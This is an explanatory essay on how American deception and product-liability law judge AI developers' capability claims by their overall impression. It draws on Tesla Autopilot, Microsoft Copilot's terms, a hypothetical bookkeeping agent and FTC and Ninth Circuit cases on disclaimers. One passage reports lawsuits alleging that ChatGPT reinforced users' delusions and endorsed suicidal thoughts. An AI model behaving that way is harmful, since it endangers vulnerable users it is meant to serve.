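# Judging AI capability claims by the overall impression they create

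## How developers describe what their AI can do, and where the descriptions conflict

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their products on stage, in interviews, and in product names, test results, technical reports and legal terms. A capability claim is any statement, image, name or figure that tells an audience what an AI product can do. Claims about a single product often conflict, and the boldest tend to reach far more people than the most cautious. When a buyer feels cheated or a user gets hurt, a regulator or a court has to work out what the company told the public. American advertising law starts from the overall impression (also called the net impression), which is what a reasonable member of the audience takes from the whole message, including what it implies. There is disagreement about how much disclaimers count under this standard.

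A hypothetical company sells a bookkeeping agent, a program that completes a whole job once someone starts it. At the launch, a presenter gives the agent a bakery's receipts for the year, and in twelve minutes it closes the books and files the tax return without anyone on stage touching the keyboard. The chief executive tells the audience that the agent replaces an accountant. In the system card, a developer's report on a model's tested abilities, limits and risks, the company's researchers disclose that the agent made a serious error in 38 of 100 comparable jobs. In the terms of service, its lawyers tell customers not to rely on the agent for tax matters. A florist who watched the launch buys the agent, lets it file her return, and gets a penalty.

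The company told her in the contract not to rely on the agent, but at the launch it told her she could stop paying an accountant. Its overall message to her depends on which of the two is treated as decisive.

### The channels

A developer has at least seven ways of telling people what a product can do. Companies divide the work differently, but the usual arrangement looks like this:

| Channel | Who usually writes it | Who usually sees it |
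|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, live or on video | Product and marketing staff | Prospective buyers, the press, investors |
| Executive's statement | The executive, sometimes with a communications team | News readers, investors, followers on social media |
| Product name | Marketing staff | Everyone who meets the product, including people who read nothing else |
| Test score | Research staff, or outside evaluators whose results the company publicises | Software developers, technical buyers, journalists |
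| System card or manual | Safety researchers and engineers | Researchers and regulators (system card); some users (manual) |
| Terms of service | Lawyers | Few users before a dispute, and lawyers and judges after one |
| Notice inside the product | Designers, with advice from lawyers | Every user, but usually after the decision to buy or sign up |

Developers tend to describe their AI more cautiously in documents that fewer people read. The notice inside the product is an exception because everybody sees it, but by then most people have already formed a view of the product.

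A lawsuit over Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, involved most of these channels. In 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet at around 60 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* collects what Tesla told people before and after the crash. The name suggested a car that drives itself. A 2016 Tesla video, with footage that later turned out to be staged, told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, the chief executive, spoke of "superhuman sensors" and predicted that soon "having a human intervene will decrease safety". But in its instructions,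 Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways, and the car sounded alerts when McGee stopped paying attention. If he ignored them, the car switched Autopilot off until he had put it in park and back into drive. These shutoffs happened 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the fatal trip.

Tesla blamed the driver, with some grounds. McGee was also speeding, and after 23 shut-offs he can hardly have believed that the car needed no driver. In June 2025 the federal judge nevertheless sent the main design claims to a jury. The judge also let the claim for punitive damages proceed, which Marquette Law School noted made it possible for the jury to hear Musk's statements.

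Microsoft describes its chatbot, Copilot, in conflicting ways. In consumer terms of use that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) calls Copilot "your personal AI companion" but also says that it "is for entertainment purposes only" and that nobody should rely on it for important advice. Android Authority, a technology news site, compared those lines with an advertisement in which Microsoft promotes Copilot as a help with business strategy. After the terms' wording spread on social media in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing, according to Windows Central. ITPro reported that Microsoft had confirmed the terms needed updating.

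That explanation is plausible but a little awkward, because Microsoft had announced the October 2025 version as a rewrite that made the terms "clearer and simpler". The terms also do not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, unless a particular app or service incorporates them. A firm that responded to the advertisement may therefore have bought a product that the sentence never applied to. Both products use the Copilot name, so a customer has to read the contract to learn which one is described as being for entertainment.

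### Disclaimers, warnings and instructions

Companies use these words loosely, but the law gives them different jobs. A disclaimer limits or qualifies a claim. A warning tells users of a danger and of the harm that may follow. An instruction tells them how to use the product without telling them what harm follows from misuse. The bookkeeping company could write any of the three about the same fault:

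- Disclaimer: "Results may contain errors, and we make no promise that they are accurate."
- Instruction: "Check every return before you file it."
- Warning: "The agent sometimes invents deductions. If you file a return that contains one, the tax authority may fine you."

The florist would learn from the warning what goes wrong and what she could lose. The instruction would give her a sensible habit but not the reason for it, so she might drop it after three returns without errors. The main thing she would learn from the disclaimer is that the company does not vouch for the output.

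Real documents mix disclaimers, warnings and instructions together. Microsoft lists ten items under the heading "Important Disclosures & Warnings", and most are disclaimers. In the item closest to a warning, the company does not promise that Copilot's answers won't defame someone or infringe their rights, and it makes the user solely responsible for publishing them. Elsewhere in the terms, Microsoft advises users to check Copilot's information before acting on it, which is an instruction. Tesla's limit on the type of road is also an instruction, unless the manual also told drivers what could happen on other types of road.

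### Two bodies of American law

Deception law protects people's choices. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", as quoted in the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, a federal agency, enforces Section 5, and consumers cannot sue under it. States have their own consumer protection statutes, which state attorneys general enforce. In most states consumers can also sue under these statutes, though they usually have to show some loss. The FTC must prove that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer (an ordinary member of the intended audience) about something material, meaning something likely to affect a decision to buy or use the product. An outline of the FTC's powers from NYIPLA, a New York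 association of intellectual property lawyers, explains that the agency does not have to prove anyone was injured. It can ask a federal court to stop the practice. In the bookkeeping case, the FTC could act the morning after the launch, before the florist had filed anything.

Product liability compensates people for harm. Its rules come mostly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes in volumes called Restatements that courts may adopt. Under the current Restatement, according to an NYU Law course outline, a commercial seller of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property. A product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. According to the definition reproduced in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, instructions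 or warnings are inadequate when reasonable ones could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call a claim based on this kind of defect failure to warn, and plaintiffs can also bring it as ordinary negligence. The injured person, or the family after a death, sues and has to prove the defect, the harm, and that the defect caused the harm. The florist lost only money, so a product liability claim would probably fail.

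The same disclaimer can therefore be judged under deception law by what people believed when they chose the product, and under product liability law by whether they knew enough about a danger to avoid it. A line such as "use at your own risk" gives them little of that knowledge.

Enforcers already use deception law against AI claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". In October at least eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws, and Iowa's attorney general accused the company of "lying to Iowans" (Associated Press, 2026, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT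 and would keep improving them. Texas also sued, naming the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside the company (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

The FTC has sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another large developer. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), a story on the news site Axios that relies on an unnamed source, reported that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and demanded marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could use these documents to compare what each company advertised with what it knew.

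Product liability suits against chatbot makers are at an earlier stage. The Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order issued in San Francisco on 3 February, consolidated a group of private suits against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. In one of the suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a defective product that failed to perform safely, according to the law journal post *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Plaintiffs in this wave of litigation often plead both failure to warn and breach of a state consumer statute, so one court may have to apply both bodies of law to the same statements.

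All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. OpenAI denies that it is, and Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument in asking a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting. Plaintiffs often cite the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over her son's suicide. The National Law Review reports that the judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims aimed at specific design features, while Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, describes the question as still open. Mondaq's reading is safer because the case settled before any decision on the merits. Deception law does not require a chatbot to be a product, because Section 5 applies to the sale of both goods and services.

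### The argument for the whole message, and the argument against

The case for judging a developer by the overall impression rests on four premises.

1. People form their beliefs about a product from the whole message, including its images, its name and what it implies.
2. Text that comes later or in smaller type often fails to correct those beliefs.
3. The developer controls every channel, and can bring the bold statements and the cautious ones into line.
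4. The law should therefore ask what the whole conveyed. A true sentence somewhere in the record is not enough.

Researchers have tested in experiments on advertisements and warnings whether small print corrects a false belief. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) based its answer largely on its own cases, reasoning that consumers may glance at a headline and never read the accurate text below it.

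Developers do not fully control what is said about their AI. Outside evaluators publish scores that a developer did not choose, and executives sometimes make unplanned remarks. But the developer decides which scores to promote and what its executives say on stage, and it can edit its own contract. Microsoft could have removed the entertainment line at any time, while the florist had no power to change any of the wording.

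People who would give disclaimers more weight start from premises that are just as reasonable.

1. Adults can read. Someone about to hand over her tax return has good reason to look at the conditions first.
2. Candid documents deserve credit. A developer that publishes a failure rate of 38 in 100 has told the truth to anyone who looks, and if that earns it nothing in court, the next developer will publish less.
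3. A clear disclaimer should count. Otherwise no company could safely advertise a useful product with known limits, and each would have to guess what impression a judge might later find.

Some law supports this. The FTC accepts that a company is not liable for every way a consumer might interpret its words. It judges claims aimed at a well-educated group, such as drug advertisements for doctors, by what that group knows, and it asks whether people could have found the missing information elsewhere. An older rule of products law went further and let sellers assume that users would read and heed a warning. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* also points out that warnings are easy to add and that too many can numb or confuse the people they are meant for. If courts discount every inconspicuous warning, developers may put more prominent ones on every screen, and users may learn to ignore them.

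Neither side defends a plainly false claim that is retracted only deep in a document, and a sentence that its own author calls out of date, like Copilot's, is hard to count as a clear disclaimer by either side's standard. They disagree about whether the developer or the reader should put the scattered statements together. This disagreement matters for the system card because it is accurate, detailed and public. The florist never opened it, though a purchasing department buying the same agent for 5,000 employees very likely did.

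## Overall impression as the legal test of deception

Under Section 5, a company is mostly responsible for reconciling its own scattered statements. The standard test for deception comes from the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception, an October 1983 letter to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented, but judges still quote it. Under this test, the FTC must prove three things: that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead, that the consumer is acting reasonably, and that the point is material.

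A seller can deceive buyers by staying silent. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sells a tax-filing agent without disclosing that the agent can't file taxes has deceived its buyers. To judge what a reasonable consumer would conclude, the agency looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it took from a 1963 appeal. If reasonable people could interpret a message in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one.

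### Which readers count

When a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. If a company markets a cure to the terminally ill, for example, the FTC considers how it would affect readers who badly want to believe it. If the bookkeeping company meant its launch video for small shops, the FTC would ask how a shop owner like the florist would respond. For a technical sheet aimed at corporate finance departments, it would assume a more expert reader. Whether a group counts as a special audience depends on the claim and how the company promoted it.

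According to a footnote in the 1983 statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so it doesn't have to mislead a majority. Much of the later argument about surveys depends on that wording.

The FTC can win without proving that the company meant to deceive. The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned a pomegranate juice company that advertised its products as protection against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Its former president argued that nobody had shown he knew the advertisements were misleading. The judges replied that the FTC needs to prove an individual's knowledge only when it seeks money, and that liability is strict when it seeks an order to stop the advertising.

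The Fifth Circuit's *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) confirms that the FTC does not have to prove intent or damage, both of which a person suing for fraud must usually prove. This fits the FTC's definition of injury, under which consumers are harmed if they would have chosen differently had they known the truth, even if the product works tolerably well.

Intent can still matter. If the company intended to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that the meaning is reasonable and material. A deliberate violation also supports a broader order.

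### How an agency or court finds the meaning

Judging whether a claim is false requires first deciding what it means. An express claim states a fact directly, so the words settle its meaning, while an implied claim conveys the fact indirectly. The Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) illustrates the difference with a car that gets only 10 miles to the gallon. One advertiser says it gets 30. Another names the car the "Miser", films it driving past one gas station after another and calls it inexpensive to run. Both deceive people about the car's fuel economy, though the second never gives a figure.

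An advertisement can imply a claim with hardly any words. The FTC took action against a bookseller that mailed advertisements printed to look like a review torn from a magazine. The paper was glossy, the left edge was ripped, and part of an unrelated article ran on the back. A sticky note addressed the recipient by first name and read, "Try this. It works! J." The agency alleged that these details together amounted to a claim that an independent reviewer had written the piece.

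To interpret an implied claim, the FTC first examines the message itself, considering the whole document, which phrases sit next to each other, and the kind of claim and sale involved. If that doesn't settle the meaning with confidence, it turns to outside (extrinsic) evidence from surveys, copy tests, experts and consumer testimony.

*Kraft* is the usual example of identifying an advertisement's claims from the advertisement itself. In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices and responded with a campaign about the five ounces of milk that go into each of its Singles. In one television advertisement, a mother admits she thought of skimping. She explains that imitation slices use hardly any milk, "But Kraft has five ounces per slice", and adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." Meanwhile, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark.

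Kraft did use five ounces of milk in each slice, and Singles did contain plenty of calcium. But processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Singles. The FTC decided that viewers would draw two false conclusions: that a slice has all the calcium of five ounces of milk, and that Singles have more calcium than imitations. It based the first finding on the word "has", the repetition of the exact amount, the "so" that joined milk to calcium, and the image of milk being poured. It based the second on the words "hardly any" and "but", and on a shot of a nearly empty glass followed by one of a glass filling to the five-ounce mark. It made both findings without a survey, and checked the survey evidence only afterwards.

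Kraft appealed, arguing that the law should require outside evidence for every implied claim. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, holding that the agency may rely on its own reasoned analysis if the claims are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". The court also rejected the defence that each sentence was literally true, because ordinary shoppers don't know that processing removes calcium.

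The D.C. Circuit applied the same approach to more guarded language. In a 2010 magazine advertisement, POM told readers that its pills were "backed by $34 million in medical research" and described individual studies as "preliminary", "initial" and "promising", which a careful scientist might read as a caution. The FTC found that a significant minority of reasonable readers would still conclude that a pill a day treats, prevents or reduces the risk of the three conditions, because everything around those adjectives was positive. The court upheld that finding and the agency's reading of an older advertisement, which showed an intravenous tube running through a bottle of juice under the headline "Life support".

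The bookkeeping company's launch included both kinds of claim. "Replaces an accountant" is close to express. Nobody said on stage that customers could skip checking the return, but the presenter strongly implied it by filing one in twelve minutes while nobody touched the keyboard. A product name on its own is harder to judge. People might take "Copilot" to mean a machine that flies the plane or one that helps the pilot, and a commissioner's intuition is weak evidence of which.

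### Copy tests

In a copy test, researchers ask consumers what impression an ad gives them. Andrews and Maronick (1995) noted that the FTC often gives such evidence substantial weight when judging implied claims, although the law doesn't require it.

A survey about the bookkeeping agent might work as follows, with invented figures. Researchers recruit 400 small-business owners and split them at random into two equal groups. One group watches the launch advertisement. The other watches a control version that is identical except that it omits the "replaces an accountant" line and shows the presenter checking the return before it is sent. Everyone then answers the same questions about what the advertisement told them. Of the 200 who saw the real advertisement, 92 answer that the agent works unaided, compared with 36 of the 200 who saw the control.

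Net share = 46% − 18% = 28 percentage points

The 18% is an estimate of how many people would give that answer whatever they watched, because they guess, agree with whatever the interviewer seems to suggest, or have read elsewhere that AI agents need no supervision. Subtracting it leaves the 28 points that the line and the missing check added. With groups of this size, chance alone could move the result by about 9 points either way, which is too little to explain a 28-point difference.

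The survey result depends heavily on the control. Suppose the company's expert designs one that drops the line but still shows the presenter's hands off the keyboard, and 38% of viewers still answer "works unaided". The net share falls to 8 points, which chance could explain. The company would argue that the advertisement misled hardly anyone. The FTC would reply that the control contained the same misleading demonstration, so the subtraction removed the effect it was supposed to measure. The FTC would have the stronger argument, but a judge would have to follow the design closely to see why. The survey's wording also matters. In *Kraft*, the FTC discounted one of the company's surveys partly because it gave people too few answers to choose from.

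No official threshold sets how many people an advertisement must mislead to count as deceptive. The best-known figure comes from *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), in which a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled 15% of buyers, or even 10%. The survey in that case dates from before control groups were usual, so the 15% is probably not a net share. Competitors can also sue each other for false advertising under the Lanham Act, and courts in those cases generally want survey evidence of an implied claim. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted 15% in such a case in 2002 but found 7.5% insufficient in 1994. As a rough guide, a net share of 15 points or more in a well-designed test should be enough, and one well under 10 probably won't be. The 28 points in the invented example would easily be enough.

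### Materiality

A false impression is legally deceptive only if it concerns something consumers care about. The FTC rarely has trouble showing this, because it presumes that several kinds of claim are material: express claims, implied claims the seller intended, and claims about health, safety, cost or the product's central function. The seller can try to rebut the presumption. The FTC also doesn't ask whether consumers have good reasons for their preferences.

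Kraft tried to rebut it. The FTC relied on company surveys in which 71% of people rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. Kraft replied that this showed only that calcium mattered, not that buyers cared about the false part of the claim, which was the difference between 70% and 100% of the calcium in the milk. In another Kraft survey, only 1.7% of people said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the loss.

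This argument is stronger than the Seventh Circuit allowed, since people can care about a subject without caring about a 30% error in it. But the 1.7% were only those who would abandon the product altogether, and under the legal test a claim need only be likely to affect a choice. Kraft's own conduct probably hurt its case more. A television network, Kraft's advertising agency, a consumer group and two government bodies had raised concerns, but Kraft kept running the advertisements while sales grew at a price about 40% above the imitations. An executive had recommended leaving the wording alone because the business was growing "due in large part to the copy". The court thought it reasonable to infer that Kraft believed the claim was helping to sell cheese.

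A claim can also be material because it affects what people do after the sale. In a 1982 complaint against Volkswagen, the FTC objected to inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which are unlikely to have been anyone's reason for buying the car. A claim that leads users to stop checking an AI agent's work would therefore be material even if none of them bought the agent because of it.

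### Whether the agency reads in its own meaning

Kraft's main complaint was that five commissioners had watched some commercials and declared how the public understood them. Its lawyers pointed out that commissioners are mostly lawyers with little experience of advertising, who serve about four years on average and already know from the complaint which hidden claim to look for. They argued that a company could test a campaign beforehand, find no false impression and still lose, so advertisers would replace factual comparisons, which help shoppers, with vague "feel good" advertising that nobody can call false.

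The Seventh Circuit answered that implied claims range from obvious to barely discernible, and that the FTC may skip surveys only for those at the obvious end. The FTC has also shown some restraint. It overruled its administrative judge and declined to find the comparison with imitation slices in a second set of Kraft advertisements, because the ads neither mentioned imitations nor prompted viewers to think of them. In an earlier case, it dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed local people had made them by hand.

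Still, the judges found the policy case for normally requiring outside evidence "compelling" and urged the FTC to settle on a consistent survey method. Judge Manion agreed with the result but worried that the agency could avoid surveys simply by declaring a claim obvious. *POM Wonderful* gives that worry some support. The FTC's staff challenged 43 advertisements and promotional items. The administrative judge found false or misleading claims in 19 of them, and four of the five commissioners found them in 36. The judge and commissioners were experienced and applied the same standard to the same material, but they disagreed about 17 items. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the commissioners but said it would have reached the same conclusion on at least the 19 without deference.

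That deference now applies in fewer cases. Intuit had advertised a version of its TurboTax software as free, although most taxpayers didn't qualify for it. A federal court refused the FTC a preliminary injunction, so the agency took the case to its own administrative judge and won. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the resulting order, holding that claims of deceptive advertising resemble common-law fraud closely enough that only a court may decide them. The Department of Justice (2026) chose not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, noting that the FTC can still sue in federal court.

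In a federal trial court, the FTC is an ordinary plaintiff and has to persuade a judge. Orrick (2026) reports that in the FTC's case against Doxo, an online bill-payment service, the judge called one express promise about fees "unequivocal and false" without a trial. But the judge found a genuine factual dispute over whether Doxo's advertisements and website as a whole created a misleading net impression, and refused to rule for either side on that question.

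The case for deferring to the agency also rests on its accumulated expertise. That expertise looks a little less secure since June 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, as MediaPost's *SCOTUS* (2026) reported. A new administration could replace the commissioners who interpret the ads. Kraft lost its argument in 1992, but it is getting much of what it wanted for claims that are neither obvious nor far-fetched, because an agency that must convince a judge has good reason to commission a copy test.

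### Whether the test protects careless readers

Another objection is that the overall impression test rewards people who don't pay attention. Older rulings could sound that way. The Seventh Circuit wrote in *Ray S. Kalwajtys v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1956) that the "buying public does not weigh each word in an advertisement". But the FTC has set a limit at least since its 1963 *Kirchner* decision, which noted that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker may still sell it under that name. The 1983 statement includes this limit in the test by judging a claim by its effect on a reasonable consumer.

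Reasonable people skim, though, and they can't check every fact. Kraft argued that nobody could think a thin slice of cheese holds five ounces of milk. The Seventh Circuit replied that the relevant belief was that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Even a careful reader would have made this mistake, because checking the claim meant calculating from the figures on a milk carton, which were for a different serving size. The court thought it unreasonable to expect this of most people.

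The FTC is also slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who disappoints them loses the next sale. The bookkeeping agent is not that kind of product, because the florist can't tell a good tax return from a bad one, which is why she used to pay an accountant. She learns of the error when the penalty arrives.

The objection is stronger against the "significant minority" rule. If 80% of reasonable viewers understand an advertisement correctly and 20% don't, the company can lose the case, and the 80% may be deprived of a useful message. The rule seems reasonable when a small change of wording would correct the minority's misunderstanding, as it would have for Kraft, but it's harder to defend when every short description of a product will mislead somebody.

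### Remedies

The FTC's most reliable remedy is an order to stop. Its orders often reach well beyond the original advertisement, a practice known as fencing in. The order against Kraft covered all its cheeses and cheese-related products, and the one against Intuit would have applied for twenty years to every product it advertised as free. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, but it limits what an order can demand. The FTC had barred POM from claiming that any food, drug or supplement treats or prevents a disease unless at least two randomized clinical trials supported the claim. The D.C. Circuit accepted a requirement of one trial but struck out the blanket demand for two, because it could keep true and useful information from consumers.

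Refunds for consumers are harder for the FTC to obtain. From the late 1970s, it used section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions, to go straight to federal court and obtain refunds as well. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the power to grant injunctions does not include the power to order repayment.

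The main route left for an ordinary deception case is section 19 of the same Act, and it is slow. The FTC must first win a final administrative order, then sue for refunds and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. *Intuit* blocks the first step for deceptive advertising cases in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the ruling has consequences for the agency's ability to obtain money. The ruling may also have effects beyond those states, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and a national AI developer does business in Texas.

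The FTC can also obtain refunds or civil penalties when a company breaks a specific rule or statute, and penalties when it violates an existing order. Otherwise it relies largely on settlements. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update May 2026* (2026) reports that TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, agreed to a proposed order with a $4 million judgment. Doxo settled for $2.1 million, according to Law360's *Doxo To Pay FTC $2.1M Over Misleading Ads And Fees*, after the judge had ruled against it under a separate statute on online subscriptions.

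The most likely federal outcome for the bookkeeping company is therefore an order to stop claiming that the agent replaces an accountant, with a payment if the company chooses to settle. If the florist wants her money back, she probably has a better chance under her state's consumer protection statute.

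## When a disclaimer corrects a misleading claim

In a deception case, the bookkeeping company would point to the line about tax matters in its terms of service. How much that line helps depends on whether it qualifies the claim or contradicts it, and on whether customers were likely to read it in time. The FTC set out the basic rule in *.com Disclosures* (2013), a guide to online advertising. A disclaimer can qualify or limit a claim so that people understand it correctly. It can't cure a false claim, and if it contradicts an important claim, the advertisement is still deceptive.

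Suppose the company had advertised that the agent "files income tax returns" and added "but not payroll taxes". The addition would clarify the claim, and a customer who read both parts would get one consistent idea of the product. But "replaces an accountant" conflicts with "do not rely on the agent for tax matters", so a customer who reads both has to choose which to follow.

The line between clarifying a claim and contradicting it is less clear than the rule suggests, because almost any limit contradicts some reading of the claim. "Free, for simple returns only" clarifies the offer for someone who took "free" to mean free for some people, but contradicts it for someone who thought it meant free for her. A court therefore has to decide what the claim meant by itself before it can decide whether the disclaimer clarified or contradicted it, and much of the litigation is about the claim's meaning.

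### What "clear and conspicuous" means

A clarification only helps people who see it, so the FTC requires a necessary disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". In 2014 it sent warning letters to more than 60 companies, including 20 of the 100 biggest advertisers in the country, after finding many advertisements that tried to fix misleading statements with fine print. In an article about the letters, the FTC described the requirement as a performance standard, meaning that a disclosure passes if consumers notice, read and understand it. The agency declined to set a type size or a number of seconds on screen, and told advertisers to think about prominence, presentation, placement and proximity.

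Prominence covers size, contrast and how long a line stays on screen. A pale sentence shown for two seconds while the bookkeeping agent closed the bakery's accounts would not be prominent enough. Presentation is mostly about wording. The FTC objects to legal and technical language, and to one advertiser's decision to put the terms of the deal after a long list of trademark notices. Placement means putting the text where people look. Another advertiser failed to do this by running a key disclosure down the side of a print ad, at right angles to everything else. Proximity is the disclosure's distance from the claim. The FTC wrote, "What the headline giveth, the footnote cannot taketh away," meaning that a footnote cannot correct a misleading headline.

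A disclaimer can also come too late. Under the 1983 policy statement, a seller who makes first contact with a buyer through deception may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. A notice that appears when the florist first opens the agent therefore doesn't excuse a misleading launch. The rule is strict, and a buyer who read the truth and paid anyway would have trouble proving a loss in a private suit. But by then the seller has already gained from the false claim, because the florist has stopped looking for an accountant.

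The FTC has since become more demanding about websites and apps. In its 2023 endorsement guides, it wrote that a disclosure in an interactive medium should be unavoidable. A disclosure behind a hyperlink doesn't meet that standard, because readers can ignore the link. The guides cover endorsements and don't bind courts, but the FTC is unlikely to be lenient with a developer that discloses its system's main limits only behind a link.

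Advertisers complain that under a performance standard they only learn afterwards whether they complied. In 2014 the FTC replied that advertisers are experts at getting noticed, and should ask how they would send the message if they really wanted to. That seems fair to a large developer, which can run a copy test with the disclaimer in place and count how many people still hold the false belief, but it's a little hard on a start-up. The agency also suggested that if a disclaimer is difficult to write, the claim may be the problem, which is useful advice for companies of any size. A company whose agent often fails can't write a good footnote to "replaces an accountant", but it could say instead that the agent "drafts your return for you to check", which hardly needs a footnote.

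The usual example of true small print that failed to correct a misleading impression is *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a federal appeals case from the Ninth Circuit. The defendants mailed checks, usually for $3.50, to individuals and small businesses. Each check was attached to a form that looked like an invoice. In small print on the form and on the back of the check, the defendants disclosed that cashing it meant agreeing to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 recipients cashed or deposited their checks, and the defendants billed them.

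The small print was entirely accurate, but the Ninth Circuit still upheld judgment for the FTC without a trial, holding that a mailing can mislead through its net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. The judges had unusually good evidence of what people had understood, because fewer than 1% of those billed ever logged on to the service. People who knew they were paying for internet access would presumably have used it.

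An AI developer often has better records than that. If the bookkeeping company's logs show that nearly all customers file within a minute of the agent finishing, few of them can be checking the return, despite the advice in the terms of service. The logs would give the company good reason to doubt that its disclaimer was working, though they wouldn't prove that the launch misled anyone, since people also skip checks they know they should make.

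### When the rest of the label counts

Small print can still help a company after *Cyberspace.com*. Companies have won several cases in the same court, mostly about groceries and household products, because of further text. In these cases a shopper sues under California's consumer statutes, and the company asks the judge to dismiss the suit before either side gathers evidence. The judge has to accept the shopper's factual allegations, so to win this early, the company must persuade the court that no reasonable consumer would have made the shopper's mistake.

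As a starting point, reasonable consumers don't have to look past a misleading package front to find the truth in small print. The Ninth Circuit held this in *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), a case about fruit juice snacks for toddlers. The box showed oranges, peaches, strawberries and cherries, but the only juice in the snacks was white grape juice from concentrate. The ingredient list on the side was accurate.

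The court distinguished that case in *Moore v. Trader Joe's* (2021). The store's honey was labelled "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey", but the plaintiffs' tests attributed only about 60% of its pollen to manuka flowers. The judges found "100%" ambiguous, because it could mean that the jar held nothing but honey, that all the honey came from New Zealand, or that the bees had visited only manuka. They thought a reasonable buyer would rule out the last meaning because of the low price, the low grade of "10+" on the label, and the common knowledge that nobody can keep bees to one kind of flower. They also expected people shopping for a specialist honey to take more care than a parent hurrying down the dairy aisle.

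Two years later, in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the court extended this reasoning to the back label of a bottle. The company sold shampoo and conditioner with the words "Nature Fusion" and a picture of an avocado on the front, and the plaintiff had thought the products were natural. The judges held that when a front label is ambiguous, the back label can resolve the ambiguity, and here the back label listed synthetic ingredients. They gave little weight to the plaintiff's consumer survey, partly because respondents had apparently seen only the front.

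Almost any phrase can have two meanings, so a company could have used *McGinity* to defend nearly every front label. The Ninth Circuit largely prevented this in *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark* (2024), a case about "plant-based" baby wipes that contained synthetic ingredients. Under that decision, a label that could mean two things is ambiguous only if reasonable consumers would necessarily need more information before concluding that the company was making a particular claim.

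Kimberly-Clark sold the wipes in two kinds of packaging. The front of some packs had the words "70%+ by weight" and an asterisk after "plant-based wipes". The court dismissed the claims over those packs and let the claims over the others go ahead. The phrase was on both kinds, so the outcome depended on a short, specific qualification that shoppers could see without turning the pack over.

Of these cases, *Bodenburg v. Apple* (2025) is the closest to software. Apple gives every customer 5 gigabytes of free online storage and sells larger plans. Lisa Bodenburg paid for 200 gigabytes and expected 205, because Apple had described the paid plans as an upgrade for people who needed more. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her suit. It read Apple's statements as promising 200 gigabytes in total, and held that a company is not liable just because a few unrepresentative customers unreasonably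 misunderstand its statements.

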